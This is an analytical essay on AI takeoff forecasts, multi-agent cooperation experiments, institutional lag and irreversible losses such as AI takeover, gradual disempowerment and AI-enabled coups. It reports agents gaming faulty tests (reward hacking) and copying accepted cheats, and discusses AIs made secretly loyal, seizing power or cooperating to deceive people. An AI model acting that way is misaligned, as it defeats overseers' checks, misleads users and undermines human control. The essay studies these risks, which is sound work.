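In November 2026 METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4 per cent.

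The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down a great deal. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone for research than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Using reports of how much AI helps with research gives mid-2028, and using Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. The group's full model gives February 2027 when limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's estimate, which concerns a single company, influenced the group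 most.

Forecasts like these can change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further change, but by November they had shortened their forecasts sharply. Most other forecasters have also had to revise towards faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public, professional forecasters and AI experts had all expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

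In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly measured how well an AI chooses experiments and learns from them, which is one part of this progress. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems and recruited 24 human experts to attempt them. The experts and the AI models only described the experiments they wanted, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers then compared how much chip time a model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score.

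The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise 16-fold.

Progress in the same runs looks much slower if one ignores chip time and only compares the quality of the final results with the experts'. By that measure, the models' performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, or grew about 1.8-fold a year. The models have become much quicker at reaching a given result, but the quality of their best results has risen more slowly.

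The tasks were also easier to score than much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for ideas with no precedent in published work and found none, but the human experts had none either.

### How long would a takeoff last?

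When a takeoff starts and how long it lasts are separate questions. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, gives a shorter estimate. He thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

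Small changes in assumptions can shift forecasts considerably. Substituting the TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Project's August model brings the median date for superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that the skills they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast.

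ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, changed the assumption about one such skill. An AI can quickly check whether an improvement in a small experiment carries over to a large one. Checking whether a higher score means that a system is really more useful takes longer, and often requires trying it in the world. If AI's judgement about the second matter improves at the fast rate in the AI Futures model, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The takeoff itself lasts only about a year and a half, because each improvement speeds up the next.

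*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether METR's estimate applies beyond AI research. The estimate is evidence that AI may soon automate AI research, but not about whether automated researchers could quickly build AI that is better than people at everything else. That might depend on data from other fields, which could take a long time to collect. AI companies could therefore change very fast, with slower change elsewhere coming later.

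### Why the rest of society may change more slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how soon it transforms society. If AI discovered promising drugs much faster, for example, patients would still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulations. Kapoor and colleagues treat this delay as changeable and want to know how much faster trials could become.

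*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. The economic historian Paul David described such a lag for electricity in his essay *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with one big motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

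Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI research is as close to full automation as the forecasts suggest. They argue that AI does far better on tasks with a clear test of success than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This fits the TasteVal finding that models contributed no wholly new ideas, though an AI might greatly speed up research without such ideas.

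The two camps disagree more about how much AI companies' progress will change the rest of society than about how fast those companies are moving. Hospitals, courts and schools can delay AI that needs their approval, but an AI company needs far fewer outside permissions to use its own models for research. The slow-diffusion view is therefore stronger for changes that many organisations must accept than for changes that one company can make alone.

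### Do AI agents settle into cooperation?

In early experiments, the answer depended heavily on the model. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, first released in 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4 behaved much like Skyrms's Trigger, never cooperating again after its partner defected once. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave groups of agents a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish, for up to twelve simulated months. Most models used it up before the end.

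Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early experiment on cultural evolution in the same year. Agents could give some of their own resources to others, and the more successful half of each generation passed on its strategies to the next. Over ten generations, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while those using GPT-4o did not. This experiment did track change over time, but it is unclear how long a generation would last in the real world.

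Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups. They asked three small models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to write strategies for three games and then turn each strategy into code. Half of the time they asked for a strategy that served the whole group, and half of the time for a selfish one. In one game, players chose whether to contribute to a common fund. In another, at least half of the players had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvested a shared resource.

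The researchers then simulated 512 people who each used one of these strategies. After playing, each person compared results with a random other person and was more likely to copy that person's choice of model and attitude if that person had done better. A few switched at random. The table gives average welfare over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, on a scale from 0 per cent, the worst total the players could get, to 100 per cent, the best.

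| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the larger groups. In the common fund game, each contribution doubles and the players share the result equally. A contributor gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from each other. If half the population is cooperative, about one in sixteen groups of four will contain only cooperators, who then do well enough for others to copy them. Groups of 64 practically never contain only cooperators, just as wells of *E. coli* rarely did unless they held very few cells.

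The shared resource can also disappear for good. If every player harvests intensively in the first round, nothing is left to regrow, and restraint in the second round can't bring it back. The paper's equations imply that a badly depleted stock recovers only if more than two-thirds of the players hold back. If half do, the stock shrinks by about a quarter each round.

Willis and colleagues measured only where the population ended up. They say their method can't show how long a real population would take to get there, since a generation might be a day or a year. Their agents also couldn't talk to each other or build reputations, which removes several of the protections for cooperation that Nowak described. The result shows what can happen when people simply copy whichever assistant gets the best results.

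*Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that models from different Chinese companies reach different cooperative equilibria. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) lists experiments in which models that reason at length took advantage of others' contributions, and one in which agents contributed just as much to a common fund when it returned nothing. Agents like those in that last experiment may cooperate from the start, but they haven't settled into cooperation in the game-theoretic sense, because they aren't responding to the payoffs. Their cooperation could last longer than the theory predicts, or end as soon as someone replaces the model.

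### How quickly cheating spreads

Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) came closer to measuring speed. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Most used the same OpenAI model.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so a correct program would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the problem. It could also cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. In most of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' earlier work, which usually labelled each program "accepted" or "rejected". These are some of the results, from several experiments with the same model:

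| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only their own task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning against it | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Seeing one accepted cheat was enough to change most agents' behaviour, without new training or the selection between more and less successful strategies that drives the replicator equation. About a third of agents cheated even when a reviewer had rejected almost every cheat they saw. Vaid suggests that the record worked partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to pass.

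To see how cheating spreads, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid programmed one agent in each network to cheat in every round, and 64 others were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share was only 12 per cent by then. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

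Not all of this cheating came from the planted cheater, since eleven per cent is about 21 agents per network and at most six of them could see its work. Vaid found a likely reason in another experiment. Agents that had seen six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14 per cent of the time, while those with an empty record never did. Agents can therefore start cheating because honesty doesn't seem to work, and others can then copy them.

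The experiment shows how fast cheating can begin to spread, but it ended too soon to show where it would settle. The share might have levelled off at 30 per cent, kept rising or fallen again. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on the next problem if they stayed in the same conversation (70 per cent against 32 per cent). A fresh agent with only the first agent's notes was hardly affected.

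Reward hacking is also not quite defection, because these agents didn't exploit their teammates. The faulty code would have harmed the people who relied on it. AI agents could cooperate very well with each other to deceive the people they work for. The study is therefore better evidence of how quickly norms can change in a group of agents than of how quickly cooperation can develop.

The choice of model made a large difference here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, far more likely to copy cheats than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

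### How long do institutions take?

Britain's industrial revolution is the standard example of a slow adjustment. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He named this lag in wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Wages began to catch up after 1840, when someone who had started work at ten in 1780 would have been 70. Over the next sixty years they rose by 123 per cent, while output per worker rose by 90 per cent.

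Allen blamed the pause mainly on a shortage of capital. The new machines made investment very profitable, and wages took off only after decades of saving and investment. Slow institutions were therefore not the whole cause. Historians also disagree about the figures, and Gregory Clark's estimates show wages growing sooner.

Factory law was slow as well. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament passed its first law to protect mill apprentices in 1802, but left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, who achieved little. It did not provide for paid factory inspectors until 1833, when it authorized four for the whole country.

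Governments have acted much faster on AI, but the European Union still needed more than five years from proposing its AI Act to being able to fine the makers of general-purpose models.

| Change | First step | Later step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection in Britain | Cromford mill opens, 1771 | Law provides for paid inspectors, 1833 | 62 years |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposes it, April 2021 | Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
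| California's law on the most advanced AI | First bill, February 2024 | A narrower law takes effect, January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Scientists publish the virus's genome, January 2020 | Britain authorises a vaccine, December 2020 | 11 months |

AI changed while the EU was writing its law. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations. If AI had improved at the slower of the two TasteVal rates, doubling every 14.6 months, the models' results relative to the experts' would have improved about 20-fold in the 63 months before the Commission could impose fines.

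California's governor vetoed the state's first bill, and legislators passed another within a year. The Covid-19 vaccine shows that institutions can move much faster in an emergency. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, and the previous record was about four. In 2020 researchers overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for production before knowing whether the vaccines worked. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that such delays are not fixed. But the fastest of these cases still took most of a year, almost as long as the whole takeoff in Davidson's model.

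Smaller institutions also lag. A survey of 4,003 American researchers found that they were adopting AI faster than their institutions could work out how to govern it (reported by Torres, 2026, in *No. 030*, a newsletter about AI in science).

### If AIs settle before people can join in

No experiment has yet tested what happens when AIs settle on ways of dealing with each other before people can take part, so what follows is an inference from the evidence above and the models in earlier sections.

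Suppose that 90 AIs and 10 human institutions have to choose between two rules for making decisions, only one of which lets people appeal. Each does better using the appeal rule if at least 40 per cent of participants use it. At the start, 32 of the AIs and all ten institutions favour it. If everyone takes part from the start, 42 per cent favour the appeal rule, and it spreads. But if the AIs begin before the institutions are ready, only 32 out of 90, or 36 per cent, favour it, and it dies out among them. When the ten institutions join, they make up only 10 per cent of the total, too few to bring it back.

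The AIs and the institutions have the same goals in both cases. But when the institutions arrive late, the population ends up on the other side of the separatrix, where the AIs might cooperate very well under a rule that leaves people out. Timing also mattered in Vaid's experiments, where a warning worked much better before the automatic check had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

People who can't keep up with AI agents can still write the rules the agents start with. For example, a designer could make the automatic check accept a program only after it has passed hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. Such a rule works at the agents' speed, and nobody has to approve each decision. But it must be in place early, and its designer has to foresee what the agents will do.

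AIs might not get so far ahead of people. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, most agents will work inside organisations that adopt them slowly, and agents can settle only where those organisations let them deal with each other. AIs that still need people to supply electricity or enforce contracts would also have a reason to wait for people to catch up. Agents would then get ahead first in fields such as programming, where companies already use them in teams.

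AI agents might also never settle for long. Companies release new models every few months, and different models behave very differently in the same situation. Like Hutchinson's plankton, agents that adapt quickly might keep adjusting to conditions that change just as quickly. People would then get new chances to change a bad arrangement, but could also lose a good one when the next model arrives.

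## Which losses during an AI transition could not be undone?

Human extinction is the clearest case, since nobody would remain to recover. People could also lose power, perhaps permanently, to AIs that seize it, to institutions that gradually stop depending on people, to a small group that uses AI to take over, or to rules that AI enforces indefinitely. The permanence of these losses is less certain, because people have recovered from tyranny and collapse many times. They would be permanent only if AI took away whatever made those recoveries possible.

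### How long is permanent?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman count a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run future was very uncertain before then and is much less so afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) and notes that a locked-in society can still change. For example, it might be bound to alternate between booms and busts. Its rulers might even be free to reform it but very unlikely to want to.

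Permanence is then a matter of probability. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first decade. How long it lasts depends on what happens to that risk later:

| Chance of falling in each successive decade | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% and so on | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on (10% divided by the number of the decade) | 74% | 59% | 47% |
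| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on (halving each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If the risk stays constant, the regime is certain to fall eventually. It is also certain to fall in the second row, but people would live under it for 10,000 years first. If the risk halves every decade, there is an 81 per cent chance that the regime never falls.

Rulers who are secure for ten years can use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, and then for another 40. Forethought's essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology to hold power forever. Past rulers couldn't keep extending their security because they died, their successors wanted different things, and invaders or new inventions disrupted their plans.

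### Extinction and violent takeover

Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have long warned that an AI might turn on people, whatever its goals, because they could otherwise switch it off or build a rival. To succeed, it would have to be stronger than everyone who would resist it, which would end the rough equality of power that Millidge thinks cooperation needs. An AI that expects to win with its first move also expects no later rounds in which people could retaliate, so the calculation that made cheating unprofitable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma no longer applies.

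An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that species with conflicting interests seldom destroy each other. People look after bees, keep away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. Greater ability would make an AI better at killing people, but also better at working with them or around them. This is a fair reason not to assume that a powerful AI must attack. But the essay accepts that people have unintentionally wiped out many rainforest species by using the land. The number of species people leave alone is weak evidence about what happens to those that live where people want to farm, and a fast-growing AI economy might need a great deal of land and energy.

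Killing everyone would also be difficult. In 2025 Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, examined whether an AI could do it with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet. They couldn't rule it out, but they found it would be extremely hard because people are numerous, widespread and adaptable. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave about 800,000 survivors.

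Whether 800,000 people could rebuild depends on whether the cause of the catastrophe remained a threat. Australia's rabbits recovered from myxomatosis partly because the virus became less deadly. American chestnuts haven't recovered, because the fungus still attacks new shoots. People might recover within centuries from a pandemic that died out, but a hostile AI could keep looking for survivors.

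Even human extinction might not end civilisation permanently. Forethought's essay estimates a more than 50% chance that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. After an AI takeover, the AIs would probably continue civilisation. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be worse than human control must therefore believe that a civilisation of AIs would be worse than a human one.

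### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and pay for labour has been around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, most people would lose that source of money, and companies would lose this reason to make what they want.

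Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Some states that live on oil revenue need their people less, so they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and pay less attention to everyone else. Cultures depend on people too. An ideology that kills its followers tends to die with them, but one that AIs spread could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or energy because AIs can outbid them for land and power. The first could lead to the second, and it would be hard to notice because the economy would be booming.

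Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would keep people fed, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. It works only as long as the state keeps acting in people's interests, and the state also has reasons to automate, such as competition with other states.

The loss of power through gradual disempowerment could become permanent because most ways of taking power back depend on refusing to cooperate. Strikers withhold their labour, taxpayers their money, and soldiers their obedience. These threats don't work against institutions that no longer need the people making them. In repeated-game terms, people could still defect, but their partner would lose nothing if they did. Gradual disempowerment therefore removes dealings that benefit both sides, and equality of power along with them.

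Jedlička (2026) gives the best reply in *Why do we need social singularity*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out resistance. In that scenario, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and almost nothing counteracts them. But new technology has often provoked organised opposition. English textile workers smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. People are also unlikely to lose influence at the same speed everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly.

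Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could be enough to cause an upheaval that stops or redirects it, which he calls a "social singularity". That makes it less likely that people would lose power gradually and without resistance, but it is weaker evidence about how a transition with more conflict would end. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička notes that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power for decades. He also accepts that people could lose control permanently. His argument is strongest if people resist early, while employers and governments still need them.

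*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a world in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be very bad, and considers it possible that AI will instead bring great abundance and freedom.

### Seizure of power by a small group

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, but that a leader with enough AI soldiers and officials would not.

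"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AIs that obey only him or her. Someone inside an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal to them, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to others they help build. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack opponents and design weapons. In each case, the group would no longer need to deal with others repeatedly on roughly equal terms.

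A country can recover from a coup by itself, as the history of short-lived juntas shows. To make the coup permanent, the group that seized power would have to turn a few years of control into many and survive pressure from abroad. AI might make both easier. A ruler who can copy loyal AI officials doesn't have to worry about who succeeds them. A small lead over other countries could also become a very large one. Suppose two countries' AI improves in the same way, with one country six months behind. If capability doubles every three months, the leader's AI is four times as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

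The main reply is that a would-be dictator would face rival companies, courts, and foreign governments with AI systems of their own. To keep it that way, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. If these safeguards hold, they preserve the balance of power that Millidge relies on. But they have to be in place before any coup, because a group that seized power would start by removing them.

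A dictator might also give up power later or have a change of heart. In its essay, Forethought accepts this but thinks it unlikely, since the people who seize power are often cruel, and dictators needn't listen to anyone who disagrees. The group might also lose control to its AIs, because it would have to rely on them and would have few people to check them. An attempted coup could therefore end in an AI takeover.

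### Lock-in of values or institutions

A group that wanted its rules to last could write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain that the group could store copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally wake an original copy to check whether the working ones had drifted. Digital storage makes such a system very durable. If each of five copies has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the survivors replace any that fail, all five fail in the same year about once in ten billion years. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a large war or a flaw common to all the copies could make them fail together.

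Some losses could become permanent without enforcement. If most future minds are AIs, their makers can choose what those AIs want, so the population might never want to rebel. People who could edit their own minds might make themselves unable to doubt their religion or party. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that countries could make threats or promises that they couldn't later take back. Losses could also become permanent without anyone meaning harm. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model how social norms change when people use AI often, and warn that AIs with fixed values could hold those norms in place.

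Lock-in differs from the other losses because it can leave the conditions for cooperation intact. Two equally strong countries could have their AIs enforce a treaty for ever. If defence became much easier than attack, many powers could hold what they had indefinitely, including whole star systems. They would deal with each other repeatedly and have every reason to cooperate, but anyone who had nothing when the borders became fixed would still have nothing. A prediction that cooperation wins in the long run would then be correct, even though the people left out had suffered an irreversible loss.

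A bad equilibrium maintained by AIs would also be hard to escape. In the models of social change described earlier, populations leave a bad equilibrium when enough players happen to depart from it at the same time. AIs that constantly correct each other's departures would prevent this.

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, criticises an earlier version of MacAskill's argument because it treats technology as what decides whether values become fixed. The post argues that technology can be neutral between competing values and that well-designed institutions can keep many ways of life going without constant war. This is a good reply to the claim that AGI must lock in values, but it doesn't show that people will choose such institutions or that those who prefer uniformity will fail.

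The argument also depends on people being able to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend and keep those goals fixed. If they can't, someone trying to found an eternal order may get something quite different, which may or may not be easier to change. Some lock-in could also be welcome, such as a lasting ban on slavery. Even so, Forethought's essay estimates that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

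### When the transition starts well

A post on LessWrong argues that ordinary humans would probably die out within decades even after a good start. It assumes that the takeoff is smooth, the first superintelligent AIs are fairly nice, and good defences stop any one of them from taking over. It also assumes that Earth gets special protection and that something like property rights survives. But in this scenario, nobody has solved alignment thoroughly enough for people to trust AI however capable it becomes.

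The danger then comes from selection. AIs can copy and alter themselves, and some lineages will gain resources faster than others. While the solar system still has plenty of unused matter, the others can still be generous. Once it runs out, the AIs that set nothing aside for people will have more resources for growth. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dream time" because wealth has grown faster than population for a few centuries, which is rare in history and may not last. The author guesses that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years later, and considers 80 very unrealistic. The author holds this view with only moderate confidence.

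The post accepts that superintelligences could probably see this coming and agree to prevent it, which would solve the problem if it happened soon enough. One commenter also expects them to manage it eventually, since destroying what they all value would be foolish. But the commenter thinks this would help humans only if some of the early AIs care about people at least a little, and if the AIs become good enough at making agreements before selection removes that concern.

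How long AIs that care for humans stay in the majority depends on how much caring reduces the number of successors they leave. Suppose 99 per cent of AIs set aside some resources for humans and therefore leave 1 per cent fewer successors per generation than the rest. They lose their majority after about 460 generations and make up only 1 per cent after about 910. If a generation lasts a month, that takes about 38 and 76 years respectively. If it lasts a day, it takes about 15 months and two and a half years. If caring reduces successors by 10 per cent instead of 1, the decline is about ten times as fast.

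The earlier date matters more, because AIs that still care about people may need a majority to impose an agreement on the rest. But AIs that go through a generation in a day might also negotiate a treaty in an afternoon. Selection would have little time to act if the first superintelligences could already make binding agreements, but if that ability came much later, the AIs might cooperate perfectly on goals that no longer include people.

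An agreement among AIs would also have to cover humans specifically, and humans would have little to bargain with. The United States returned some land to Native Americans after it had secured the continent, but usually not good land. But people need only a tiny part of the solar system. Another reader pointed out that if a region can be defended with reasonable effort, falling behind would mean losing the chance to expand to other stars rather than dying out. So the argument depends heavily on whether defence stays easier than attack once resources become scarce, which nobody yet knows.

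### Resilience and mutual checks

Many people think permanent loss is unlikely because societies are good at absorbing shocks. *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread slowly, recommends many overlapping protections instead of restricting AI to a small trusted group, whose members could fail together or abuse their position. Another LessWrong essay expresses hope that AI will make agreements much easier to find, negotiate and check. A broad coalition of people and AIs could then pay for secure software, screening of synthetic DNA and early warning of epidemics. If the coalition did this well, even AIs much stronger than any one person might gain more by joining it than by attacking it.

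This view has historical support. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and the population recovered. Germany and Japan became democracies after the Second World War, as did most of Eastern Europe after 1989. But in all these cases, the people who rebuilt were still needed. Jedlička stresses how often societies have corrected themselves, but also warns of survivorship bias, because societies that failed to recover are not around to provide examples.

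Having several checks on power also helps much less if they tend to fail together. Suppose courts, the press, voters and the army each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop a takeover. If they fail independently, all four fail only 0.16 per cent of the time. If one cause weakens them all, the figure could be close to 20 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues expect a shared cause. Companies can use wealth from AI to influence laws and public opinion, and governments can use AI to influence voters, so the same automation may weaken every check at once.

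Resilience is therefore most convincing as an answer to a pandemic, a cyberattack or an attempted coup, where people can see the danger and most institutions still depend on people. It is least convincing as an answer to gradual disempowerment, which erodes the institutions that are supposed to resist it.

### Telling the losses apart

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, how complex laws have become, and how far AI has taken over policing and the courts. These measures would show how much control people have handed over, but not whether they could take it back. A better test would be whether people can still reverse something that those in charge want to keep.

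| Loss | Evidence that people could recover | Evidence that the loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, war or economic collapse | Survivors have food, land and knowledge, and the cause has gone | Too few survive, or something keeps attacking them |
| AI takeover | The AIs still need people to run power stations and make chips | AIs can build and repair everything they use |
| Gradual disempowerment | Strikes and elections still change what companies and governments do | The state can raise money, keep order and fight without its citizens |
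| Seizure of power | Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and rivals abroad have comparable AI | AIs loyal to one group run the police and army, and no rival can match them |
| Lock-in | People have recently changed an important rule, and the AIs enforced the new one | The AIs enforce the old rule even against those who wrote it |

Some of these tests are possible now on a small scale. A city could suspend an automated service for a month to see whether its staff can still do the work, or a company could check whether its managers can overrule its AI agents without halting the business. A government that waits until a crisis to try switching off its automated police may discover a problem too late to fix it.

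## Does the long-run outcome still matter if the transition decides who survives?

The long-run outcome still matters, mainly because it determines how much people lose if the transition goes wrong. The better life would be afterwards, the more it is worth giving up to get there. But a forecast of long-run cooperation matters much less if AIs would cooperate just as well without humans, or if events during the transition determine which equilibrium follows.

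### Keynes's storm

In *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923), the economist John Maynard Keynes discussed the theory that doubling a country's money supply doubles its prices. He thought this was probably true eventually, but wrote that "in the long run we are all dead" and criticized economists who, in a storm, could say only that the sea would later be calm.

The same complaint applies to forecasts about AI. Even if competing AIs eventually cooperate, people who die or lose all power in the first ten years won't benefit, and the forecast doesn't help them protect themselves. On this view, people facing those risks should ignore the forecast and focus on the transition.

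Keynes also objected, less famously, that the upheaval of a transition might change prices permanently. By his rough figures, British prices fell by a third between October 1920 and October 1922, while the amount of cash fell by only about 14 per cent. Much of the difference arose because people and firms held on to more of their purchasing power instead of spending it. He added that habits changed by such an upheaval don't return to exactly what they were. If he was right, a forecast that ignores the transition can be wrong about the long run too.

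In *Are we all dead in the long run?*, Tooze asks whether there is more than one long run and who "we" are, and both questions matter for AI.

### What five points of safety are worth

Let *p* be the chance of getting through the transition without irreversible loss. Let *L* be the value of the long run in that case, and *R* its value otherwise. The expected value of the long run is then

pL + (1 − p)R

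On this scale, 1 is roughly the best future people could realistically achieve, and 0 is a future in which civilisation from Earth makes the universe no better or worse.

Suppose first that *R* is 0. Raising *p* by five percentage points adds 0.045 if *L* is 0.9, but only 0.015 if *L* is 0.3. Someone optimistic about the long run should be willing to give up three times as much for the same increase in safety. Keynes's remark is a good reason to work on the transition, but it doesn't justify ignoring what comes after, because the long-run outcome affects how much a safer transition is worth.

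The formula leaves out what people suffer during the transition. A war that killed a billion people might not lower *L* if the survivors' descendants flourished. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use a similar formula with a separate term for everything before 2100. They write for longtermists, who think almost all the value at stake lies in the far future, so for them this term hardly affects the total. For people who care mostly about those now alive, this term may be the larger part of the total.

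Multiplying an average *p* by an average *L* can also mislead, because the two may be linked. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and would otherwise reach 19 per cent of the best possible value. If it is badly run, it has a 38 per cent risk and would otherwise reach 1 per cent. The average value without a catastrophe is 10 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world was badly run, so the future they saved is worth only 1.9 per cent on average.

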